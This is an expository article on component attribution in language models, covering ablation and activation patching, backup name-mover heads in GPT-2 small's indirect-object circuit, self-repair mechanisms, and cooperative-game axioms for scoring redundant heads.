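# Which axioms should component attribution satisfy when a network has backup circuits?

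## Attention heads, ablation and the backup head problem

Component attribution is a way of explaining a particular behaviour of a neural network by dividing the network into parts and scoring how much each part contributes to that behaviour. A component is any part that a researcher can intervene on separately. Here the components are mostly attention heads, small units in a language model that carry information from one word of a text to another. Researchers usually score a head by removing it and measuring how much worse the model does.

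This test can miss important heads when a network has backups for them. GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three of its 144 attention heads are mainly responsible for writing that name into the output. Researchers measure success on this task by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer (Mary) minus its score for the wrong one (John). In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three heads on sentences of this kind. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, although the three heads' own output had been raising it by about 2.5, because other heads made up most of the loss. Removing any one of these backup heads from the intact model also lowers the logit difference very little,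 so a researcher who only removed heads one at a time would find hardly any that seemed to matter.

### What an attention head does

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). GPT-2 small then passes these vectors through 12 layers. Each layer holds 12 attention heads and one further block, the MLP, which processes each position separately. No layer overwrites the vectors. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to them, and the running sum at each position is the residual stream. If x<sub>i</sub> is the residual stream entering layer i, h<sub>i,j</sub> the output of head j in that layer and m<sub>i</sub> the output of the MLP, then

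x<sub>i+1</sub> = x<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> h<sub>i,j</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) + m<sub>i</sub>.

After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, and it "attends to" the positions with large weights. It then adds a transformed copy of the information at those positions to the stream at the current position. Researchers number heads by layer and by place within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

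Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can replace one head's term and continue the computation, or estimate how much that term alone raises Mary's logit relative to John's. But every later component takes the sum as input. If a researcher removes a head in layer 9, the heads in layers 10 and 11 receive a different input and produce different outputs. The measured damage therefore combines the effect of losing the head with the response of later components. When that response offsets part of the damage, researchers call it self-repair.

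### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a component means replacing its output with an uninformative value. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation uses its output on another text.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, which mapped the Mary-and-John circuit, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used mean ablation. They reasoned that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", which preserves the grammar of the sentence but removes the information about which name occurs twice. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker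 and colleagues, 2023) reports the objection that both zero and mean ablation can put the model into states far from any that real text produces. Replacing a component's output with its output on another input avoids much of this problem.

Activation patching generalizes this last idea. The researcher runs the model on one input, saves a component's output, and inserts it into a run on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. In our example, the clean prompt is the Mary-and-John sentence, the corrupted prompt is the Alice-Bob-Charlie sentence, and the component is head 9.9, which copies "Mary" to the output.

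- **Noising** runs the model on the clean prompt and gives head 9.9 its output from the corrupted prompt. The head no longer supplies "Mary", and the fall in the logit difference shows how far the model needed it. Resample ablation is noising under another name.
- **Denoising** runs the model on the corrupted prompt and gives head 9.9 its output from the clean prompt. The rise of Mary over John shows how far this one head is enough to restore the answer.

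In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of noising and denoising head 9.9 on 1,000 prompt pairs of this type. Noising the head lowered the logit difference by 0.29, while denoising it raised the difference by 2.58, about nine times as much.

### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues named the task indirect object identification (IOI). Two people appear in the first clause of a sentence, one of them, the subject, appears again in the second, and the model has to predict the other, the indirect object. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The 2.57 given earlier is the intact model's score on a different set of prompts,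 and the 2.29 comes from zero ablation, so neither is directly comparable with the 3.56.

A circuit is a subset of components said to carry out a behaviour. The IOI circuit has 26 heads in seven roles. Together they find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The table lists them for the Mary-and-John sentence.

| Role | Heads | Acts at | Attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
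| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token | second "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token | "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last token | "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | last token | varies |

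The circuit first detects that "John" is repeated, and it does this in two ways. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" directly to the first and record its position. Induction heads get the same information through the previous-token heads, which have already copied "John" onto the next token, "went". An induction head at the second "John" attends to "went" because "went" carries that copy. Elsewhere, induction heads help a model continue a phrase it has seen before, but in this circuit their output points to the first "John".

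S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) bring the result to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name-movers away from John. They write two signals, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. Wang and colleagues built prompts that reversed or scrambled each signal separately and found that position had more than twice the effect of the name. The logit difference was close to 2.31 × *position* + 0.99 × *name*, where each variable is 1 if its signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and *name* is 0 if the name is random.

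The name-movers then attend to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy it. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the representations of many names through each head's copying matrix. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Negative name-movers have the same attention pattern but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guessed that this hedging protects the model from confident mistakes.

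Whether a method finds these heads depends on the corrupted prompt, since patching detects only components whose output differs between the two prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads by noising. With three-name corruption, induction head 5.5 ranked second. With a corruption that only swaps the two names, which leaves a repeated name in place, all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26.

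### How the backups came to light

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, mainly using path patching, a version of activation patching in which the inserted value travels only along chosen routes. They first patched the direct route from each head to the logits. Corrupting this route hurt performance most for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and improved it for 10.7 and 11.10. They then applied the same procedure to the inputs of those heads to find the roles of earlier heads.

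The earlier analysis had not revealed the backup heads. Wang and colleagues had noticed that several heads performed each role, and to check that they had found them all, they knocked out the three name-movers together. They expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching with those heads knocked out, heads that previously had slight positive effects were now the main contributors. The negative heads reduced the logit difference less than before, and one of them, 10.7, now increased it. From the heads that now supported the right answer, they kept as backups eight that had no other role and whose effect exceeded 2%, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. They suggested that training with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, had rewarded robustness, but they left the question of the cause open.

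Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name-movers in the intact model. Two others attend equally to both names, one attends more to the first "John", and one follows the second. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues retested them, three of the four that resemble name-movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) had about the same effect whether or not the name-movers were working. Head 10.2 fits the original account much better, since ablating it lowers performance by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 once the name-movers are removed. Head 11.2 hurts the answer in the intact model but helps it once the name-movers are removed.

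The published label covers more than one kind of head, so two narrower terms are useful. A primary head does a job in the intact model and has another head that can replace it. A dormant backup does little in the intact model and takes over when a primary head is removed. The word "dormant" is open to dispute, since *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) attributes the apparent takeover to a steady opposing influence that was already present before the removal.

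### An old circuit that is still the test case

This work dates from 2022 and used a model that was already small then, but it remains the standard test in 2026. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call IOI the most common benchmark for methods that locate behaviour in a network, and the nearest thing to a known right answer in a realistic language model. It is useful for studying the backup problem because Wang and colleagues removed heads in groups, which most later circuit studies do not do. *ObserverBench* (2026) takes the name-mover, backup and negative groups as given and uses them to test whether a method that predicts the effect of an ablation can also choose the right intervention.

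These details should not be assumed to hold in other models. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for heads with the same roles in three models with about a billion active parameters. In Pythia 1B, the previous-token heads mattered most, and ablating them cut accuracy by 82 percentage points. The most important heads were the S-inhibition heads in OLMo 1B (32 points) and the name-movers in OLMoE 1B-7B (18 points). Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the 99.3% reported by Wang and colleagues. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy on the task at 79.7%. Scores from different IOI experiments should be reported with their prompts and scoring rule.

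### What an attribution axiom is

An attribution axiom is a condition, set before any scores are computed, that every fair or informative score should meet. Each of the usual axioms seems reasonable on its own. A head that makes no difference should score zero. Two heads that are interchangeable in every removal experiment should score the same. The scores of all the heads should add up to their combined effect. If the aim is to describe how the model works without intervention, a head that does the job should score higher than one that doesn't.

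Suppose a primary head has a perfect backup, and the model answers correctly as long as it has either one. Removing one head does no damage, but the model fails if both are removed. If a head's score is the damage from removing it alone, both heads get zero, and the scores do not add up to the damage from removing both. Making them add up requires giving credit to heads whose individual removal changes nothing. Equal treatment then requires an even split, because removal experiments cannot be used to tell the two heads apart. Yet only the primary head writes the answer in the intact model, so an even split misdescribes what the model is doing.

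Giving all the credit to the primary head fixes that, but the backup then gets the same score as a head with no connection to the task. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single heads in the intact model can fail to separate the two cases, because a dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have identical activations, gradients and single-ablation effects. This may be acceptable to someone who only wants to describe the intact model, but disabling the behaviour requires removing the backup as well, and a score of zero doesn't identify it.

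## How models repair themselves after an ablation

To measure self-repair, researchers compare two quantities. A component's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the right answer's logit while the rest of the model stays fixed. Its ablation effect is the change in that logit when the researcher replaces the output and lets later layers respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as

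self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the ablation effect and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit and its replacement adds nothing, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made the first large comparison of the two quantities for whole layers. They studied Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model with 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced each layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. They expected ablation to reduce the answer's logit by at least the layer's direct effect, since it can also disrupt later layers that use the missing output, but the reduction was smaller for most layers and prompts.

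In their examples, attention layer 20 increased its contribution after they removed an earlier attention layer, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which lowered the logit of the favoured answer in the intact model, lowered it less once the attention layer supporting that answer was gone. When they ablated middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response came mostly from attention when they ablated early layers, and almost entirely from MLPs by layer 23.

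McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why the two responses are easy to confuse. A component writes x, which normally equals the input u, and a later component adds f, so the output is x + f. If f = −x, the later component always cancels the first one, and the output is zero with or without it. If f is 0 when x = u and u otherwise, the later component supplies u only when the first one fails, and the output is u with or without it. Ablating the first component leaves the output unchanged in both cases, although that component normally produces the output only in the second case.

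### Repair of single heads

Rushing and Nanda tested whether models also repair themselves on ordinary text when a single head is ablated. They ablated each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its training data, and ran similar tests on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama 7B. A head usually matters on few tokens, so they looked separately at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. They found repair after ablating many of the heads in later layers.

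On average, repair was partial, so ablating a head still lowered the logit a little. The amount varied widely between tokens, from later components restoring almost nothing to the model doing better without the head. For head 20.14 of Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token was a poor predictor of the damage from ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that repair probably has no single explanation. They were fairly optimistic about circuit discovery, because a few heads matter far more than the rest and can still be found when repair is partial. That argument is weaker on narrow tasks such as IOI, where repair can be nearly complete.

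### Backup heads and copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that the name-movers' output in the IOI circuit has opposite effects on where two groups of later heads attend. When the name-movers write "Mary", backup heads attend less to "Mary" and negative heads attend more. Ablating the name-movers reverses both changes, so the backup heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, while the negative heads attend to it less and stop lowering its logit.

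The second response follows from what negative heads do on ordinary text. Take the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should end with "war":

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, here "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small suppresses words that earlier components predict and that already appear in the text. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression and estimate that it accounts for 76.9% of what the head does across the model's training distribution. If a researcher removes the components that predict the repeated word, the head has nothing to suppress. On IOI sentences the repeated word is the right answer, so less suppression looks like repair. After ablating the name-movers, McDougall and colleagues added up the changes in all later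 heads' contributions and found that the two negative heads supplied 39% of the total.

It is less clear what keeps the backup heads inactive. Removing the "Mary" direction from the name-movers' output barely changed most backup heads, so they must respond to something else in that output. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) later removed the primary heads' output from the input to selected backup heads but left it in place for every other component. The backup heads did not compensate as they do after a full ablation, which suggests that they also respond to changes elsewhere in the network.

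### Rescaling by the final LayerNorm

Before converting the residual stream into logits, a model divides it by a number proportional to its length. This step is called LayerNorm, and it can produce repair even if no later head or MLP responds. Let S be the divisor in the intact model and S′ the divisor after the ablation. For a head whose output goes straight to the final stream, Rushing and Nanda derive

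Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

Heads that support the same answer tend to write in similar directions, so removing one usually reduces the residual stream's norm. The normalization divisor then falls from S to S′, which makes every remaining contribution larger. If the right answer's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The 2% rescaling therefore offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 lost.

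Rushing and Nanda checked the sign of this change on one head of Pythia-160M, using the tokens where the head mattered most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For some heads, zero ablation even raised the right answer's logit. Rushing and Nanda calculated the figure usually summarized as LayerNorm's share of self-repair, up to about 30%, by dividing by the head's direct effect, not by the total repair. They also limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%, because the unlimited shares are often extreme, and they treat the figure as a rough indication.

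### MLP neurons that stop erasing

Each MLP neuron writes a fixed vector scaled by its activation. Some neurons partly cancel an earlier head's output. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, the two together add 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x even though the head's direct effect was x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

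"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found that a few neurons often do much of the repair in an MLP layer. When one late head of Llama 7B was ablated, the most responsive of the layer's 11,008 neurons compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The responsible neurons change from prompt to prompt. For one head of Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons also made small changes that partly cancelled out, so these few neurons are only part of the MLP response.

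### Softmax repair and GIM

Repair can also happen inside a single head. A head gives each earlier position an attention score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If a researcher suppresses one score, softmax moves the weight to other positions. The head's output hardly changes if those positions hold similar information. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) identified this effect in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* and called it attention self-repair. The effect makes the components that determine the head's scores look unimportant.

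The same problem affects gradients, which researchers use to estimate the effects of many components at once. A gradient gives the change in the output per tiny change in one internal value. Let a<sub>j</sub> be the attention score of position j, s<sub>j</sub> its weight, z the output logit and g<sub>j</sub> the gradient of z with respect to s<sub>j</sub>. Then

∂z/∂a<sub>j</sub> = s<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>k≠j</sub> s<sub>k</sub>(g<sub>j</sub> − g<sub>k</sub>).

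If all the positions with substantial weight contribute equally, the differences g<sub>j</sub> − g<sub>k</sub> between them are zero, and only terms for positions with tiny weights remain in the sum. For example, if three positions have weights 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and contributions 1, 1 and 0, the gradient for the first score is 0.49 × 0.02 × 1, or about 0.01, even though the first two positions together determine the output.

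Edin and colleagues correct for this with GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), which changes the gradient calculation in three ways and leaves the model's forward computation unchanged.

- **Softmax.** GIM recomputes the weights at a temperature of 2, which makes them more even. In the example, the third weight rises to 0.09 and the right-hand side of the formula to about 0.04.
- **LayerNorm.** GIM treats the divisor as a constant, which removes the rescaling effect.
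- **Multiplication.** If two multiplied values depend on the same input, an ordinary gradient counts that input twice. With an input of 3 and multipliers of 4 and 5, the product is 12 × 15 = 180, but the gradient estimate of the input's effect is 360. GIM halves it.

One benchmark measured how well circuits preserved the model's performance across four tasks and four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. GIM scored 2.13 on average, the next-best method with results for every task and model scored 1.56, and ordinary gradient patching scored 0.93. On a second measure, which ignores whether a component helps or hurts, GIM roughly matched the next-best method.

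The softmax correction seems to contribute the least of the three. In a related test that scored input words on yes-or-no questions, using Llama 3.2 1B, GIM scored 0.69 for finding the words that mattered. Its score fell to 0.36 without the LayerNorm correction, 0.45 without the multiplication correction and 0.68 without the softmax correction. Softmax repair is still common. Edin and colleagues counted between 65 and 1,200 cases per input on average, depending on the model and dataset, though they chose their cut-offs only to get a countable set.

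GIM estimates what would happen if several attention scores changed together. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with a firing squad in which either of two shots would kill. Stopping only one soldier wouldn't prevent the death, so each soldier's responsibility shows only when both are stopped. They note that the joint estimate is the wrong one for an intervention that would change only one score.

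### Larger models

The 2023 and 2024 studies did not determine how repair changes with model size. Gupta and colleagues tested this on IOI sentences in six Pythia models trained on the same data. In each model, they ablated enough name-moving heads to reduce the logit difference by about 0.8, then split the response into its parts. Positive values in the four middle columns indicate repair.

| Pythia model | Removed | Less suppression | Other heads | MLPs | LayerNorm | Remaining damage |
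|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models ended up slightly better than before the ablation, while in the three larger ones more than half of the damage remained. A small model's tolerance for ablation is therefore a poor predictor of a larger model's. The main repair mechanism also differs between neighbouring sizes. At 410M it is reduced suppression, and at 1B it is compensation by other heads.

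Backup heads still matter in the larger models. Gupta and colleagues repeated the ablation while holding the responding heads at their intact outputs. At 12B, the damage rose from 0.58 to 0.88, although the heads' net response had been only 0.07. At 1B, holding the one head responsible for most of the response changed the damage only from −0.23 to −0.13, but when they also held the copy-suppression heads, the damage rose to 0.82. Apparently, either kind of repair can replace the other, so blocking one can make it look unimportant, for the same reason that a primary head can look unimportant when ablated.

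Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Chinchilla 7B restored about 70% of the loss at its middle layers and Pythia 6.9B restored roughly a third, although the Chinchilla experiment, by McGrath and colleagues, removed whole layers and tested factual recall. An informal post, *Redundant Attention Heads in Large Language Models For In Context Learning*, describes repeated repair in Llama 3 8B on a task in which the model must infer a rule from pairs of numbers. Ablating every attention head in layers 10 and 11 left the answer largely intact, and heads in layer 13 became strongly active. Ablating layer 13 had a similar effect on layer 15.

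Ahmad and colleagues question whether these responses involve anything switching on. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ from +1 (intact) through 0 (no information about the answer) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. The contributions of later components instead followed a nearly straight line,

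E(λ) = *own* + γλ,

where *own* is the part that does not depend on the signal and γ is the strength of the connection to it. Of 81 components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those pushed against the signal. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads they could test fitted the same pattern, and all seven pushed against the name-movers.

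This is good evidence against a switch, but it comes mainly from one task and from components chosen because they write words related to truth. It also does not rule out dormant backups. If *own* is 1 and γ is −1, a component contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when the signal is gone. A researcher who only removes or keeps heads would get the same results from this component as from a switch.

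### Separating duplicates, backups and rescaling

An ablation can also have a small effect without any repair. Two heads might always do the same job, and either might be enough. Such duplicates are easy to miss when the score saturates, as accuracy does once the right answer has the highest logit. Removing one head normally reduces the logit difference by that head's own contribution, unless one head is enough for a later component to work.

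Removing both heads exposes both duplicates and dormant backups, so it doesn't distinguish them. A researcher can distinguish them with three measurements taken after removing only the first head, provided they calculate all direct effects with the intact model's LayerNorm divisor.

| Cause | Second head's direct effect | If later heads stay at their intact outputs | If the LayerNorm divisor stays at its intact value |
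|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate heads | Already present, unchanged | Same damage | Same damage |
| Dormant backup | Near zero, then rises | More damage | Little change |
| Rescaling | Unchanged | Same damage | More damage |

A negative head gives nearly the same results as a dormant backup, since holding its output fixed also increases the damage. However, its direct effect starts below zero and rises towards zero. Real ablations often mix these causes, and the 1B result shows that researchers should hold groups of responding heads fixed together as well as separately.

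### Why models repair themselves

Nobody ablates a model in ordinary use, so it is unclear why training would produce repair. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as a cause when they found the backups in the IOI circuit. Dropout can't be necessary, because Chinchilla 7B was trained without it and still shows the Hydra effect. It might still strengthen repair. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, than in GPT-2, but the two families differ in other ways too. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components and so reward robustness.

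Some repair may be a by-product of mechanisms that are useful for other reasons. Rescaling follows from the arithmetic of LayerNorm. Head 10.7, the copy suppression head described above, makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, although McDougall and colleagues note that this may not be why such heads form. Gupta and colleagues propose that smaller models favour the right name too strongly in their middle layers and correct this later. The logit difference does peak before the final layer in the four smaller Pythia models but not in the two larger ones. But the peak disappears when the researchers compare the right name with the whole vocabulary instead of the other name, so this explanation depends on how they measure the answer.

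Rushing and Nanda discuss iterative inference, the broader idea that each layer reduces the error remaining in the current stream's estimate of the answer. If one head fails to copy the name, the error remains and a later head can correct it. Two of their observations fit this idea. Backup heads start copying names when they receive the name-movers' usual input, and some heads write less when researchers add those heads' own output back to their input. But models do not seem to repair the loss of previous-token and induction heads, and Rushing and Nanda note that circuits with several dependent steps are hard to explain as repeated small corrections.

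Other kinds of damage provide only indirect evidence. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only models on clean number sequences and found that they could still continue sequences with corrupted entries. Robustness can therefore appear without training on that kind of damage, although a corrupted input differs from a missing head. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that repair of head 9.9 grew steadily as GPT-2 small trained further on IOI sentences, until an abrupt shift. This links repair to learning the task but doesn't identify the cause. None of these ablation studies trained models that differed only in whether they used dropout, which would most directly test the oldest explanation.

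## Treating an ablation experiment as a cooperative game

Cooperative game theory studies groups whose members achieve something together, and how to divide the result among them. A game consists of a set of players and a rule that assigns a number to every possible group of them. In an ablation experiment, the players are the heads, and a group's number is how well the model performs when all the other heads are ablated.

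### Players, coalitions and payoffs

Let N be the set of players. A coalition S is any subset of N. The heads in S keep working, and the researcher ablates the other players. Components that are not players, such as the MLPs, run as usual. The payoff function v gives the model's performance v(S) for every coalition. By convention the empty coalition has payoff zero, so a researcher subtracts the score of the model with every player ablated. The marginal contribution of head i to a coalition S that does not contain it is

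v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

A head's marginal contribution to a coalition S is its leave-one-out effect when S contains all the other players and its add-one-in effect when S is empty. A null player is a head whose marginal contribution to every coalition is zero.

Some interpretability work already uses payoff functions without calling them games. To test whether a circuit is complete, Gong and colleagues keep the heads in a set C active, mean-ablate the rest, and measure the logit difference. In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) define a more general payoff as the model's average output after an operator restricts its internal representation to the chosen heads or features.

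Five experimental choices fix v.

| Part of the game | Experimental choice | Example from the IOI task |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Which components the researcher may ablate | The name-movers and their backups |
| Absence | What replaces an ablated output | The head's mean output on three-name sentences |
| Response | Whether later heads recompute their outputs | They recompute |
| Payoff | Which metric scores the model | Logit difference |
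| Averaging | Which prompts count | Sentences from 15 templates |

### Two small games

In the two-head game, the model succeeds if at least one of heads P and B is working.

| Heads working | none | P | B | P, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three-head game adds a head U, for "upstream", that the other two depend on. The model succeeds if U and at least one of P and B are working.

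| Heads working | none | U | P | B | U, P | U, B | P, B | U, P, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the IOI circuit, P resembles a name-mover such as 9.9, B a backup name-mover such as 10.2, and U an S-inhibition head, whose output determines which name the later heads avoid. The real circuit has several heads in each role and a payoff that varies continuously. Its redundancy is also less extreme than in the two-head game, where removing either head alone does no damage and all the damage comes from removing both. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name-movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

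A head's marginal contribution can rise or fall as the coalition grows. In the three-head game, P adds nothing to the empty coalition, 1 to {U}, and nothing to {U, B}. U adds nothing to the empty coalition but 1 to any coalition that contains P or B. Zheng and Raskutti's method for finding redundant features relies on "null monotonicity", the condition that a feature which adds nothing to one coalition adds nothing to any larger one. Both U and P violate this condition, as heads that work in sequence generally will.

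### Which heads, which metric, which prompts

A coding error can make the players something other than the intended heads. GPT-2 small joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads into one long vector and multiplies it by a matrix, which mixes them, before adding the result to the residual stream. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited an existing program that zeroed a head-sized slice after this mixing. Such a slice contains a bit of every head's output, so the program removed part of every head instead of all of one head. On a task of repeating a four-word sequence, its scores had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from zeroing the slice before the mixing. The two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

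Whether a model seems to have separate machinery for each task also depends partly on the size of the players. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified circuits for six tasks in five models, once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the players and once with single MLP neurons. With the larger players, ablating another task's circuit hurt a task almost as much as ablating its own. The gap was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy under one attribution method and 5.4 under another. With neurons, a task's own circuit mattered far more to it than other tasks' circuits did.

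The choice of metric can make independent heads look redundant. Suppose the logit difference is −0.5 without P and B, and each head adds 1 regardless of the other. The heads are independent when measured by logit difference. When measured by accuracy, the model is wrong with neither head and right with one or both, which is the two-head game. Accuracy can also be too low to reveal a head's contribution. In Huang's tests, GPT-2 small got 0% of a set of addition questions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy and no head could show a positive leave-one-out effect, although the log-probability of the right answer still varied.

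Another common payoff is closeness to the intact model's predictions. No coalition can then score higher than the full set of heads, so no head can have a negative leave-one-out effect. Negative name-mover 10.7, which lowers the logit difference, would count as a contributor because removing it changes the model's predictions.

Averaging over prompts can hide redundancy. If either head is enough on half the prompts and the other half need both, the average payoff is 0.5 for P alone, 0.5 for B alone and 1 for both, the same as for two heads that never interact. Li and Subramani's results suggest that this risk is larger for small units. The components that recurred in at least half the prompts made up 88.6% of a typical prompt's circuit, although many of them were MLP blocks. For neurons, the figure was 3.9%.

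### What stands in for an absent head

An ablated head still has to output something, and the replacement can carry information of its own. Take a neuron with activation 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one. The midpoint, 5, says nothing about which statement the model is reading. Zero lies well outside that range. Ahmad and colleagues place any replacement value a on their scale of signal strength with the formula

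λ = 2(m − a)/Δ,

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the activation on the opposite statement minus the activation on the current one. On the true statement, zero ablation lands at 2 × 5/(4 − 6) = −5, which is five times the signal for the wrong answer. On the false statement it lands at +5 and strengthens the right answer. Mean ablation lands near 0 on average, but individual pairs can end up far from it when their two activations are close together.

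When a network has a backup, the replacement value used in the ablation directly changes the payoff. A later component that contributes 1 − λ supplies 1 when the replacement removes the signal (λ = 0) and 2 when it reverses the signal (λ = −1). The same coalition therefore looks better or worse backed up depending on a value the researcher may never have examined.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information that the head carried. Spoofing is the harm the replacement value does by carrying information from a different input or by conflicting with the other heads. Suppose a model relies on one component to choose between two equally likely labels. If the component's information is missing, the model should give each label a probability of 50%. If the replacement value comes from an input with the other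 label, the model puts all the probability on the wrong label.

To reduce spoofing, they replace the component with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argmin<sub>a</sub> E[D(M(X), M<sub>a</sub>(X))],

where M(X) is the intact model's prediction on input X, M<sub>a</sub>(X) is its prediction when a replaces the component, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two predictions are. A replacement drawn at random, without regard to the input, does the average damage of many constants, and the best constant can't do worse than that average.

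Li and Janson compared the methods on the IOI task for all 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small. Their reference was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with unrelated names.

| Ablation | Mean damage (KL divergence) | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Optimal damage as a share of this damage, median component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 | 11.1% |
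| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as the best constant, and it also ranked the components differently. The methods also disagreed for larger coalitions. When Li and Janson searched for circuits that keep 1,000 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, the divergence was 62% lower under optimal ablation than under mean ablation, and 88% lower than under resample ablation.

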